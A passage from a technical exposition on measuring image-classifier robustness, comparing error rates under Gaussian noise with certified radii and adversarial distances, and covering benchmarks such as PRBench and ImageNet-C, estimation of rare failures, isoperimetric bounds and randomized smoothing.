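The most common summary is mean accuracy at a single $\sigma$. It is easy to read, but which of two networks scores higher can depend on the $\sigma$ chosen. A curve of accuracy against $\sigma$ shows where the ranking changes, though it still averages over images.

Every point on the curve should come from the same network. Ford and colleagues also report accuracies of 94.8%, 90.4%, 77.5% and 62.2% at noise levels 0.025, 0.075, 0.15 and 0.25, but they trained a separate network for each level and tested it at that level. A single network tested at all four levels could do much worse at some of them.

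An alternative is to fix the error rate and report the $\sigma$ at which an image reaches it. Ford and colleagues use 1% and assign $\sigma = 0$ to images that the network gets wrong without noise. Franceschi and colleagues use a similar noise scale but base it on changes of prediction, so an image that the network consistently misclassifies can get a high or even infinite value.

The $\sigma$ at which an image's error rate reaches 1% distinguishes between images that all have error rates near zero at a low $\sigma$. It is also less sensitive to sampling error than the error rate itself. Under the half-space model, the interval from 0.48% to 1.83% in the example above corresponds to an uncertainty of only about 11% in $\sigma$. However, it does not show how quickly the error rate rises beyond 1%, and the error rate can cross 1% more than once, because more noise can lower it if a thin band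 of errors surrounds the image and correct labels return farther out.

Some researchers divide accuracy under noise by accuracy on clean images. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, call this ratio a robustness score. Their standard network, which sorts photographs into five equally common animal classes, had a clean accuracy of 83% and a score of 0.81 under Gaussian noise, so it labelled about 67% of noisy images correctly. A high score does not imply high accuracy, because a classifier that labelled every photograph as a bird would have a score of 1 but an accuracy of only 20%, with or without noise.

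The PRBench benchmark has a similar weakness, because its main noise score covers only the images that a network labels correctly without noise. The table below uses Zhang and colleagues' PRBench results for the ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10. The noise is Gaussian, with a scale $\gamma$ that also limits the change to any one pixel value. Multiplying the score by clean accuracy gives the percentage of all test images that keep a correct label under noise, averaged over the noise draws.

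| Training | Clean accuracy | Score at γ = 0.03 | Score at γ = 0.08 | Score at γ = 0.1 | All images, γ = 0.03 | All images, γ = 0.08 | All images, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 96.2 | 61.9 | 44.2 | 91.2 | 58.7 | 41.9 |
| With Gaussian noise | 93.3 | 99.2 | 92.2 | 83.4 | 92.6 | 86.1 | 77.8 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8 | 99.5 | 96.7 | 94.5 | 83.4 | 81.0 | 79.2 |

The adversarially trained network has the best benchmark score at every noise level. When accuracy is measured over all test images, the noise-trained network is ahead by nine points at $\gamma = 0.03$ and by five at 0.08, and it falls behind only at 0.1. At the lowest noise level, even the ordinary network labels more images correctly than the adversarially trained one.

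Zhang and colleagues exclude misclassified images so that wrong predictions that stay the same under noise do not count as robustness. They corrected earlier code that had included these images. Scoring the images as zero, as one of the papers they cite recommends, would serve the same purpose and make networks with different clean accuracies easier to compare.

### Pixel scale and normalisation

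The same value of $\sigma$ can describe very different amounts of noise, depending on the units. A noise level of 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 is 25.5 on the 0-to-255 scale and 0.2 on the −1-to-1 scale that Laugros and colleagues use. Franceschi and colleagues base their units on the total variance over all pixels, so the same noise level is 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image.

Many networks also normalise their inputs by subtracting an average colour and dividing by a standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.25, noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ added after normalisation is equivalent to noise with $\sigma = 0.025$ on the original pixels. For an image whose nearest error is 0.23 away in the original pixels, the half-space model gives an error rate of 1% if the $\sigma = 0.1$ noise is added before normalisation and effectively zero if it is added after. If the normalisation divides red, green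 and blue by different numbers, isotropic noise added afterwards is not isotropic in the original image. Adding the noise to the 0-to-1 pixel values, before any normalisation, avoids both problems.

### Clipping

Gaussian noise pushes some pixel values below 0 or above 1. An image file cannot store such values, so many programs clip them to the nearest limit. Clipping almost never affects a mid-grey pixel at $\sigma = 0.1$, but it resets a black pixel to 0 whenever the noise is negative, which is half the time.

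Clipped noise on a black pixel has a mean of $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, about 0.04 at $\sigma = 0.1$, instead of zero. Its average squared size is half of $\sigma^2$. On an entirely black CIFAR-10 image, clipping reduces the typical length of the noise from 5.54 to 3.92, but the image becomes brighter overall. This brightening has length $0.04\sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 2.2$, whereas unclipped noise moves an image by about 0.1 along any one direction. A network that is sensitive to overall brightness could be less accurate under the clipped noise, even though that noise is shorter.

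Many photographs have bright skies or dark backgrounds, where clipping pixel values to the valid range changes the added noise. The clipped noise differs from image to image, so formulas for isotropic Gaussian noise no longer apply exactly. Researchers who report accuracy under noise should state whether they clipped the noisy images.

PRBench appears to clip the noise itself, since it requires the perturbation of every pixel value to stay within $\gamma$ and Gaussian noise is unbounded. Gaussian noise with $\sigma = \gamma$, clipped to $\pm\gamma$, has a standard deviation of $0.72\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.08$ that is 0.057, almost the same as the 0.058 of uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1. The ordinary ResNet-18 scored 61.9% under this Gaussian noise and 61.7% under the uniform noise. If this reading is right, the table's $\gamma = 0.1$ column corresponds to noise with a standard deviation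 of about 0.07.

### Compression and severity levels

ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2018, tests classifiers on ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, including Gaussian noise, at five levels of severity. The published images are JPEG files, and JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice, which alters the noise as well as the photograph.

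Ford and colleagues compared those files with images that they added noise to in memory and never saved. At the highest severity of Gaussian noise, a network trained with such noise labelled 57% of the images correctly in memory and 10% from the files. In one example, it correctly labelled a space shuttle with 99% confidence in memory but labelled the compressed version a submarine, although the two versions look almost identical to a person.

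Compression also changes how networks compare. Averaged over the five severities, the noise-trained network reached 67.5% accuracy on images kept in memory, against 40.3% for an ordinary one. On the published files, the noise-trained network reached 40.3% and the ordinary one 36.6%, so an advantage of 27 points shrank to less than 4. Even without added noise, compression lowered the ordinary network's accuracy from 68.2% to 62.5% on images with slightly reduced contrast. The corresponding CIFAR-10 benchmark stores its images uncompressed, so it does not have this problem.

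The severity levels are labeled 1 to 5, but they are not equally spaced in difficulty. As the contrast reduction became more severe, the ordinary network's accuracy in memory fell from 68.2% to 63.4%, 53.9%, 30.7% and 9.7%. An average over the five levels therefore depends on where the benchmark's designers placed them. For Gaussian noise, looking up the $\sigma$ for each level and reporting accuracy at each one is more informative.

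### Estimating rare failures

Plain sampling becomes impractical when misclassifications are very rare. The standard error of $\hat q$, as a fraction of $q$, is about $1/\sqrt{nq}$, so a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 observed misclassifications. If the network misclassifies one noisy sample in a million, this takes about 100 million runs of the network for a single image.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use multilevel splitting, a method from the 1950s that breaks one rare event into a chain of common ones. A noisy copy is an error when its margin, written $m$ below, is zero or less. Choose thresholds $\ell_1 > \ell_2 > \dots > \ell_K = 0$ and set $\ell_0 = \infty$. Then

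$$\Pr[m \leq 0] = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr[m \leq \ell_k \mid m \leq \ell_{k-1}].$$

Each factor can be as large as 10% even if their product is tiny. The adaptive version of the method chooses the thresholds as it goes:

1. Draw $N$ noisy copies of the image and compute their margins.
2. Set the next threshold so that the 10% of copies with the lowest margins fall below it. If that threshold would be negative, use zero and record the share of copies at or below it.
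3. Discard the copies above the threshold and duplicate the others at random until there are $N$ again.
4. Move each copy through a series of small random steps. Reject any step that takes it back above the threshold, and accept the others at a rate that preserves the original noise distribution.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches zero, then multiply all the recorded shares.

The random steps are necessary because duplicates contain no new information. If six thresholds each keep 10% of the copies and 30% of the final set are errors, the estimated error rate is $0.1^6 \times 0.3$, or 3 in 10 million. With 10,000 copies and 1,000 steps per copy, each tenfold drop in the error rate adds 10 million runs, whereas plain sampling needs ten times as many runs as before. The advantage therefore grows from small for moderately rare errors to very large for extremely rare ones.

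Webb and colleagues first tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Other researchers had already checked 500 properties of this network exactly and found that 172 could fail. Splitting found a failure for all 172, typically in about three seconds each. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws took about three minutes per property and missed eight of the rarest failures. Where plain sampling produced a reliable estimate, the two methods agreed closely.

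They also agreed on image classifiers, including a CIFAR-100 network with about two million parameters. There, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate, compared with about an hour for plain sampling. These tests used uniform noise, but splitting works for any noise distribution one can sample, including an isotropic Gaussian.

If the noise cannot cause an error on an image, the threshold never reaches zero. Webb and colleagues stop the search once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, $e^{-250}$ in one experiment, and report an error probability of zero. This does not prove that there are no errors, because the copies move toward errors by following a gradual fall in the margin and can miss a small region where it drops suddenly. The copies may also fail to spread out properly if they take too few steps, and CIFAR-10 images needed more steps than the smaller MNIST digits.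 Repeating the run shows how much the estimate varies, but every repeat could miss the same region.

### Certificates for random noise

Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, provide a formal guarantee with plain sampling. They draw $N$ noisy copies, compute the lead of the correct class over a chosen rival in each, and take the smallest lead. If it is not negative and

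$$N \geq \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + 1\right),$$

then the probability that noise puts the rival ahead is at most $\varepsilon$, with confidence $1 - \alpha$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$ and $\alpha = 10^{-5}$, this requires 25,026 draws. The number doesn't depend on the size of the network, the number of pixels or the noise distribution. Using the full margin instead of the lead over one rival covers all the wrong classes at once.

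The condition is stricter than necessary. If the true error rate were above $\varepsilon$, the chance of seeing no errors in $N$ draws would be less than $(1 - \varepsilon)^N$. Setting this bound equal to $\alpha$ gives 11,508 draws, fewer than half as many as the condition requires. This is the same calculation as for 1,000 draws without an error, but at a higher confidence level.

Anderson and Sojoudi used their condition to search for the largest range of uniform noise they could certify on MNIST networks. They compared the results with PROVEN, an earlier method that first encloses the network's scores between linear functions and then bounds the probability of an error. On ReLU networks, the sampled certificates covered ranges about 7 to 44 times as large as PROVEN's. For linear classifiers, where PROVEN's first step is exact, the two methods' results were much closer. Each MNIST certificate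 covered confusion with only one randomly chosen wrong class, so the range that is safe for all nine could be smaller.

The search tries many noise ranges with fresh samples, and each attempt has a chance of producing a false certificate. With 20 attempts at $\alpha = 10^{-5}$, the combined chance could be as high as 0.02%, which is negligible. A tighter limit on $\varepsilon$ is a bigger obstacle, because certifying an error rate below one in a million by this condition would take 25 million draws, all of them correct.

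### Probabilistic robustness

Many applications can accept a small, known failure rate. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes probabilistic robustness as a compromise between average-case and worst-case performance, in which a classifier must withstand most perturbations instead of all of them. An image passes if its noise error rate is no higher than a tolerance $\rho$, and the score for a test set is the share of images that pass:

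$$\Pr_{x \sim p}\left[q(x) \leq \rho\right].$$

Some papers, including PRBench, also use "probabilistic robustness" for the average of $1 - q$, which can differ greatly from the share of images that pass. If every image has an error rate of 1%, the average is 99%, but the share that passes is 100% at $\rho = 1\%$ and zero at $\rho = 0.5\%$. If 1% of images are always misclassified and the rest never are, the average and the share that passes are both 99% at either tolerance.

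For noise with a fixed maximum size, lowering the tolerance $\rho$ toward zero brings the test close to the worst-case criterion. The tolerance cannot be zero for Gaussian noise, because such noise has some chance of reaching any region of errors, however distant.

In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues report both scores for uniform noise of up to 8/255 per pixel value, again only for images that the network labels correctly without noise. The ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 averaged 97.6%, but 89.8% of images had an error rate of at most 1%. For the adversarially trained version, the figures were 99.6% and 98.0%. Network design also has a large effect. With uniform noise of up to 0.1, the ordinary ResNet-18 averaged 61.7%, while ViT-Large, a much bigger network pretrained on other images, averaged 92.1%.

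PRBench draws only 100 noisy copies per image, which is enough to estimate average accuracy over thousands of images but too few to decide whether one image meets a 1% error tolerance. An image passes if it has at most one error in 100 draws, so an image with a true error rate of 2% would still pass 40% of the time.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) reports average scores at higher noise scales. Its method resembles adversarial training but gives less weight to the most damaging perturbations.

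| Dataset and network | Training | Clean accuracy | Score at scale 0.1 | Score at scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 93.8 | 49.8 | 16.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Adversarial (PGD) | 82.0 | 95.3 | 77.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Probabilistic adversarial | 82.4 | 95.5 | 80.6 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | Ordinary | 70.4 | 25.5 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | Adversarial (PGD) | 49.6 | 92.1 | 59.0 |
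| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | Probabilistic adversarial | 50.0 | 92.3 | 67.1 |

At noise scale 0.1, the new method improves on ordinary adversarial training by only 0.2 to 0.3 points, too little to establish a difference without repeated training runs. At scale 0.2, the gain is 3.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.1 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 scores of 92% are far above the clean accuracies of about 50%, so they must exclude images that the networks misclassify without noise. If all test images are counted, the CIFAR-100 score of 67.1% at scale 0.2 falls to about 34%.

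## What each measurement implies about the other

The certified radius and the noise error rate both depend on where the errors lie around an image, but neither determines the other. Two simple artificial classifiers show this, one for each direction. Trained networks are far more regular than either.

### From a certificate to noise

If an image has certified radius $r$, noise shorter than $r$ cannot change its correct label. The noise error rate therefore satisfies

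$$q \leq \Pr\left[\|\delta\| \geq r\right].$$

Nearly all noise vectors have length close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so the right-hand side jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 as $\sigma$ passes $r/\sqrt{d}$. For a CIFAR-10 image with $r = 0.5$, the jump comes at $\sigma = 0.5/55.4 \approx 0.009$, a little over two brightness steps. At $\sigma = 0.0085$ the certificate guarantees an error rate below about one in a million. At $\sigma = 0.0095$ more than 99.99% of noise vectors are longer than 0.5, so the certificate guarantees almost nothing. Guaranteeing a similarly low error rate at $\sigma = 0.1$ would take a certified radius of about 5.8, but the best networks with a known Lipschitz constant certify little more than half of CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 0.42.

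A classifier can fail almost everywhere outside its certified ball. Take an image $x$ and a two-class classifier with the single score

$$F(x') = 0.5 - \|x' - x\|,$$

where a positive score gives the correct label. The score has Lipschitz constant 1 and equals 0.5 at the image, so the certified radius is 0.5, which is exactly the distance to the nearest error. Every input beyond that distance is an error. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the probability that a noise vector is shorter than 0.5 is below $10^{-2500}$, so the classifier gets essentially every noisy copy wrong despite a perfect certificate.

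*PixelDefend* (2017) describes a similar but less artificial classifier. It combines an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a generative model that measures how unlike a natural image each input is. The combined classifier returns the network's label for natural-looking inputs and a random label for all others. It gives random labels to 175 of 10,000 clean test images, but to 9,874 of the same images after small random perturbations. Its calculated accuracy is 90.6% on clean images and 11.0% on perturbed ones, compared with 92.0% and 87.3% for the original network. The combined classifier has no certificate, but it shows that ordinary test accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness to noise either. *PixelDefend* suggests that the noise robustness of real networks may come from how they are designed and trained, since the dataset alone does not ensure it.

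### From noise to a certificate

A classifier could be correct everywhere except inside a ball of radius 0.01 whose centre is 0.05 from the image. The nearest error is then 0.04 away, and an attacker who knows where the ball is can reach it in one step. Gaussian noise at $\sigma = 0.1$ lands in the ball with probability below $10^{-7000}$. No feasible number of noisy copies would reveal the error, so sampling alone cannot certify any radius, however small.

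Noise can also miss a very large region. Suppose the classifier is wrong on every input at a distance between 0.05 and 5 from the image and correct elsewhere. At $\sigma = 0.1$, fewer than one noisy copy in a trillion lands closer than 5, so the measured error rate would be zero even though a step of 0.05 in any direction causes an error. A test at $\sigma = 0.05$ would reveal the errors, because typical noise then has length 2.77. Testing at several noise levels therefore catches some hidden errors, but no noise level would find the ball of radius 0.01.

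Proofs about simple learning problems show the same asymmetry. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* considers linear regression with Gaussian inputs. Requiring the model to withstand every perturbation increases its error on unperturbed inputs in any dimension, but this added error vanishes as the dimension grows if the model may fail on a fixed positive share of perturbations, however small.

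Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, study how often random perturbations reveal a nearby flat boundary. If the boundary is at distance $r$ and the perturbations are uniform in a ball of radius $s$, they prove that the probability of an error is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{r^2}{s^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image and perturbations up to ten times as long as $r$, this is about one in ten million. Sutton and colleagues conclude that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension. That conclusion assumes a fixed perturbation length, but Gaussian noise with a fixed $\sigma$ gets longer as the dimension grows. Substituting $s = \sigma\sqrt{d}$ into the formula gives a limit of $\tfrac{1}{2}\exp(-r^2/2\sigma^2)$, which does not depend on $d$.

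Another experiment used small networks trained to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. In the median pair, a gradient-based attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. Each of these images was then tested with 2,000 random perturbations. When the perturbations were up to twice as long as the attack's, 0.17% of the images were misclassified at least once. The share was 2.6% at five times the length and 41% at ten times. On ImageNet, where the dimension is much higher, a standard pretrained network failed on only 2.5% of images at ten times the length.

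Random perturbations were much less effective than chosen ones, but the networks still failed far more often than the theorem would allow if the boundary were flat. For 2,000 draws at ten times the attack's estimate of the distance to the nearest error, the theorem predicts errors on at most 0.02% of CIFAR-10 images, but the observed rate was 41%. An overestimate of that distance by about 60% could alone explain the difference. Boundaries that bend toward the image, or errors in many directions, could also contribute.

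### What a known Lipschitz constant adds

Counting errors shows only which side of the boundary each noisy copy is on. The margins of the same copies contain more information, and a valid Lipschitz constant $L$ turns it into a guarantee. Let

$$M = \mathbb{E}\left[m(x + \delta)\right]$$

be the mean margin under noise. If $M$ is positive, the noise error rate satisfies

$$q \leq \exp\left(-\frac{M^2}{4L^2\sigma^2}\right).$$

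The proof uses Gaussian concentration. A function $g$ with Lipschitz constant $K$ rarely strays far from its mean under Gaussian noise, whatever the dimension:

$$\Pr\left[g(\delta) \leq \mathbb{E}\,g(\delta) - t\right] \leq \exp\left(-\frac{t^2}{2K^2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad t > 0.$$

*Robust nonparametric nearest neighbor random process clustering* (2016), a paper on an unrelated problem, uses the same standard inequality for deviations above the mean. Applying it to $-g$ gives the version for deviations below the mean. The margin changes by at most $\sqrt{2}L$ per unit of distance, as shown in the proof of the certified radius, so $K = \sqrt{2}L$. An error requires the margin to fall from its mean to zero or below, so $t = M$. Substituting these values of $K$ and $t$ gives the bound.

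For $M = 1$ and $L = 1$, the bound is about one in 70 billion at $\sigma = 0.1$, 1.8% at $\sigma = 0.25$ and 37% at $\sigma = 0.5$. Establishing the bound at $\sigma = 0.1$ by counting errors would take hundreds of billions of noisy copies without an error. Estimating $M$ takes far fewer copies, because the same concentration inequality applies to the average of the sampled margins. With 1,000 copies at $\sigma = 0.1$, the probability that the true mean is more than 0.02 below the sample average is less than one in 20,000. A sample average of 1 therefore supports a bound of about four in 100 billion, whereas 1,000 copies without an error show only that the error rate is below about 0.3%.

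The clean margin $m(x)$ cannot replace $M$, because noise can lower the margin whichever direction it moves the input. For example, the classifier with score $0.5 - \|x' - x\|$ has a clean score of 0.5, but its mean score at $\sigma = 0.1$ is $0.5 - 5.54 = -5.04$. Using the clean score would give an error bound of about four in a million, although the classifier is almost always wrong under this noise. A negative $M$ also gives a tiny number, because $M$ is squared, but that number bounds the probability of a correct label rather than an error.

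The clean margin does guarantee something weaker. Noise of typical length can lower the margin by at most $\sqrt{2}L\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so

$$M \geq m(x) - \sqrt{2}\,L\,\sigma\sqrt{d}.$$

With $L = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the subtracted term is 7.84 on CIFAR-10. A clean margin above 7.84 means a certified radius above 5.54, so this argument needs a certified radius as large as the length of the noise vector. If the margin changes linearly near the image, the positive and negative effects of noise cancel and $M$ equals the clean margin. For curved functions, only measuring $M$ under noise gives a useful value.

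The bound is also useful only if $L$ is reasonably small. For Brau and colleagues' ordinary 56-layer network, a mean margin of 10.2 at $\sigma = 0.1$ and a slope that never exceeded 146 would only guarantee an error rate of at most 78%.

### Errors near noisy images

A noise error rate also limits how far the errors can be from the noisy copies themselves. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Ford and colleagues apply to the error set of a classifier. If noise lands in the error set $E$ with probability $q$, then for every distance $\varepsilon \geq 0$,

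$$\Pr\left[\mathrm{dist}(x + \delta, E) \leq \varepsilon\right] \geq \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(q) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

The older isoperimetric inequality is that a disc has the shortest perimeter of all shapes with a given area. The Gaussian version replaces area with probability under the noise, and discs with half-spaces. A half-space gains the least probability of all sets with the same $q$ when expanded by $\varepsilon$ in every direction, so any other error set with that $q$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of at least as many noisy copies as the half-space does.

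The right-hand side reaches one half at $\varepsilon = -\sigma\Phi^{-1}(q)$. If the error rate is 1% at $\sigma = 0.1$, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 0.47. These bounds hold for any classifier, whatever the shape of its boundary. Adversarial robustness on noisy images therefore requires a very low error rate. For the median noisy copy at $\sigma = 0.1$ to be at least 0.5 from an error, the error rate can be no higher than 3 in 10 million.

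The half-space model and the inequality both give 0.23, but they measure from different images. The half-space model estimates the distance from the clean image to an error, while the inequality limits the distance from a typical noisy copy to an error. The inequality does not limit the distance from the clean image, because that image is a single point that Gaussian noise hits with probability zero.

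For example, suppose a classifier errs on every input more than 5.71 from the clean image and on no others. At $\sigma = 0.1$, about 1% of noise vectors are that long, so the classifier errs on about 1% of noisy copies. A typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the clean image and only about 0.17 from an error, as the inequality requires. The clean image's distance to the nearest error is almost 25 times the half-space estimate. A positive noise error rate therefore does not prove that the clean image is vulnerable to small perturbations.

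A summary can easily omit this restriction. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, trained a network to recognise whether a curve in a synthetic drawing crosses itself. PGD perturbations of length 0.15 reduced its accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%, and Gaussian noise of the same length reduced it much less. They offer the isoperimetric inequality as a partial explanation, and paraphrase it as the result that frequent errors under noise imply errors at smaller distances. Their attacks start from clean drawings, and for that case the implication needs an extra assumption about the shape of the error set.

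Combined with a Lipschitz constant, the inequality also gives a sharper version of the concentration bound. Let $\mu > 0$ be the median margin under noise. At least half of the noisy copies have a margin of $\mu$ or more, and no input closer than $\mu/(\sqrt{2}L)$ to any of these copies can be an error. Applying the inequality to this half of the copies gives

$$q \leq \Phi\left(-\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{2}\,L\,\sigma}\right).$$

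This is the half-space formula with distance $\mu/(\sqrt{2}L)$, proved as an upper limit for a boundary of any shape. For $\mu = 1$, $L = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, it limits the error rate to 0.23%, about one-eighth of the 1.8% that the concentration bound gives for a mean margin of 1.

### Tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks

Ford and colleagues tested whether clean images behave as the half-space model predicts. For each test image, they found the noise level $\sigma$ at which the error rate reached 1%, then used PGD to search for the error nearest to the clean image. If the boundary were flat, that error would be at a distance of $2.33\sigma$, so a plot of distance against $\sigma$ would be a straight line.

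On CIFAR-10, they compared an ordinary network, one trained on images with noise of up to $\sigma = 0.4$, and one trained adversarially. On ImageNet, they compared only an ordinary network and a noise-trained one, because they could find no suitable adversarially trained network. Most points lay close to the line. The adversarially trained network was farthest from it, with errors farther away than its noise error rate would suggest. On average, both kinds of training increased both the noise level and the distance. Noise training had the larger effect on the noise level, and adversarial training had the larger effect on the distance.

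The test has three limitations. Each plotted point gives the medians for 50 images, which makes individual exceptions hard to see. The search stopped at distance 1, which the line reaches at $\sigma = 0.43$, so the prediction is untested for the most robust images. Every PGD distance is also only an upper bound on the true distance. If PGD missed closer errors, points that appear to be on the line belong below it, and the incomplete search could also explain part of the adversarially trained network's departure from the line.

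With noise at $\sigma = 0.08$, the classifier labeled 0.1% of copies of the panda photograph "miniature poodle". That rate predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, not far from the one PGD found at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found one at 0.024. The rate of one wrong label can therefore roughly predict the distance to that label, but another wrong label may be much closer.

In another demonstration, Ford and colleagues averaged a large number of misclassified noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image whose error rate was about 1.7% at $\sigma = 0.05$. A typical copy is at distance 2.77 from the original, but the average was only 0.33 away and the network still misclassified it. Averaging cancels the parts of the noise that point in unrelated directions and keeps the part that the errors share. We would expect them to share a part if they all lie beyond the same boundary. PGD found an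 error at 0.12 for this image, close to the 0.11 that the half-space formula predicts.

Ford and colleagues also tested the isoperimetric inequality directly. They drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, searched for the nearest error to each copy with 200 steps of PGD, and took the median distance. For all five networks, these medians were close to the largest value the inequality permits. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training moved errors farther from noisy images, mainly because it lowered the error rate under noise. The relationship between that rate and the distance to the nearest error stayed nearly the same.

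The limit applies to the true median distance, which PGD can only overestimate. A measured median close to the limit therefore doesn't prove that the error set is shaped like a half-space. If a stronger attack found closer errors, the networks would be less robust than the maximum their noise error rates allow.

### One phenomenon or two

Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples and errors under noise are "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon". This would be false of classifiers in general, because neither measurement can logically replace the other. The score $0.5 - \|x' - x\|$ has a valid certificate but fails almost totally under noise. In the example with the small ball of errors, accuracy under noise is near-perfect even though there is an error at distance 0.04.

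The claim is much stronger for trained image classifiers, because training does not usually produce isolated balls of errors or spheres of errors centred on test images. Ford and colleagues plotted slices that each contained an image, a noise error and a PGD error, and the two errors often belonged to one connected region with a nearly straight edge. In those cases, the errors closest to the image belong to a region that noise also reaches. This evidence supports the conclusion that a network with a 1% error rate at $\sigma = 0.1$ probably has an error within a distance of a few tenths from the clean image.

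Even trained networks don't always satisfy the half-space assumption. Some of Ford and colleagues' slices show more complicated boundaries, and an adversarially trained MNIST network violates the assumption. Paiton and colleagues found close errors in 50 perpendicular directions, which no single flat boundary could produce. The half-space relationship can hold approximately for the median image without describing the whole error set.

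Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, distinguishes whether failures exist within a given distance from whether a particular procedure can reach them. A single robustness score tends to merge the two questions. Noise and PGD are both such procedures, and they may reach the same region of errors at very different rates. Ford and colleagues can therefore be right about a common cause even though the two measurements give different estimates of how serious the problem is.

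### Reading high and low scores together

For a single image, a high adversarial score means a large certified radius, and a high noise score means a low noise error rate. Both scores depend on $r$ and $\sigma$. The half-space formula converts the noise error rate $q$ into an estimated distance, $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(q)$, which can be compared with the certified radius.

When both scores are high, the image is safe from every perturbation inside the certified ball and from most noise at the tested level. The noise test adds information when $\sigma$ is above $r/\sqrt{d}$, because the certificate then covers almost none of the noise. The noise test does not extend the certificate, so an attacker who can perturb the image by slightly more than $r$ might still succeed.

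An image can have both a large certified radius and a high noise error rate. Suppose the certified radius is 0.5 and the error rate is 5% at $\sigma = 0.1$. The half-space estimate of the distance to the boundary is 0.16, but the certificate rules out any error within 0.5. The boundary near this image therefore cannot be a single flat surface. It probably bends toward the image, or there are errors in many directions. The image is still protected against an attacker limited to 0.5, but the classifier is unsuitable for sensors that produce this much noise.

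Ordinary networks often have a tiny certified radius and a low noise error rate. More noise samples cannot show whether the certificate is loose or an error is nearby, but an attack sometimes can. If the attack finds an error much closer than the half-space estimate, the network has a weakness that random noise rarely hits.

When both scores are low, a nearby error is likely, though this isn't certain from the scores alone. A strong attack will usually find one at roughly the half-space distance. If it doesn't, the attack may be faulty. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that had seemed robust only because their gradients were too small for attacks to follow, and none of them improved accuracy under Gaussian noise.

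## How randomized smoothing turns noisy predictions into a certificate

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into a new one that adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the most common answer. We can use these noisy answers to certify a radius for the new classifier, but not for the ordinary one, because however many noisy copies we test, they may miss an error right next to the image.

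### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Let $h$ be the base classifier, which returns one label for any input. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $h$ gives most often under noise:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ \Pr\left[h(x + \varepsilon) = c\right], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose $h$ gives label $A$ to noisy copies of $x$ with probability at least $p_A$, and gives every other label with probability at most $p_B$, where $p_B \leq p_A$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that $g$ then returns $A$ under every perturbation shorter than

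$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

With two labels, $p_B = 1 - p_A$, so the radius simplifies to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the radius is 0.13 for $p_A = 0.6$, 0.64 for $p_A = 0.9$ and 1.16 for $p_A = 0.99$.

The theorem holds for any $h$, including a network of any size or design, or even a random function. Applying it doesn't require knowing the weights or Lipschitz constant of $h$.

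### Why a half-space is the worst case

When an image is perturbed by a fixed $\delta$, the Gaussian distribution of its noisy copies shifts by $\delta$. We know only that $h$ returns $A$ with probability $p_A$ before the shift. In the proof for two labels, we look for the base classifier with this $p_A$ that returns $A$ least often after the shift.

Such a classifier should give the other label to the points that become much more likely after the move. The density at a point $z$ changes by the factor

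$$\exp\left(\frac{\delta \cdot (z - x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which depends only on how far $z$ lies in the direction of $\delta$. The worst classifier therefore returns $A$ up to a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$ and the other label beyond it. This is an application of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about statistical tests from 1933.

For the probability before the move to be $p_A$, the boundary must be at distance $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$. The perturbation brings the image closer to it by $\|\delta\|$, so the probability of $A$ falls to

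$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

The lower bound on the top label's probability stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With more than two labels, the same argument bounds the runner-up's probability above by $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \|\delta\|/\sigma)$, and the two bounds are equal when $\|\delta\| = R$.

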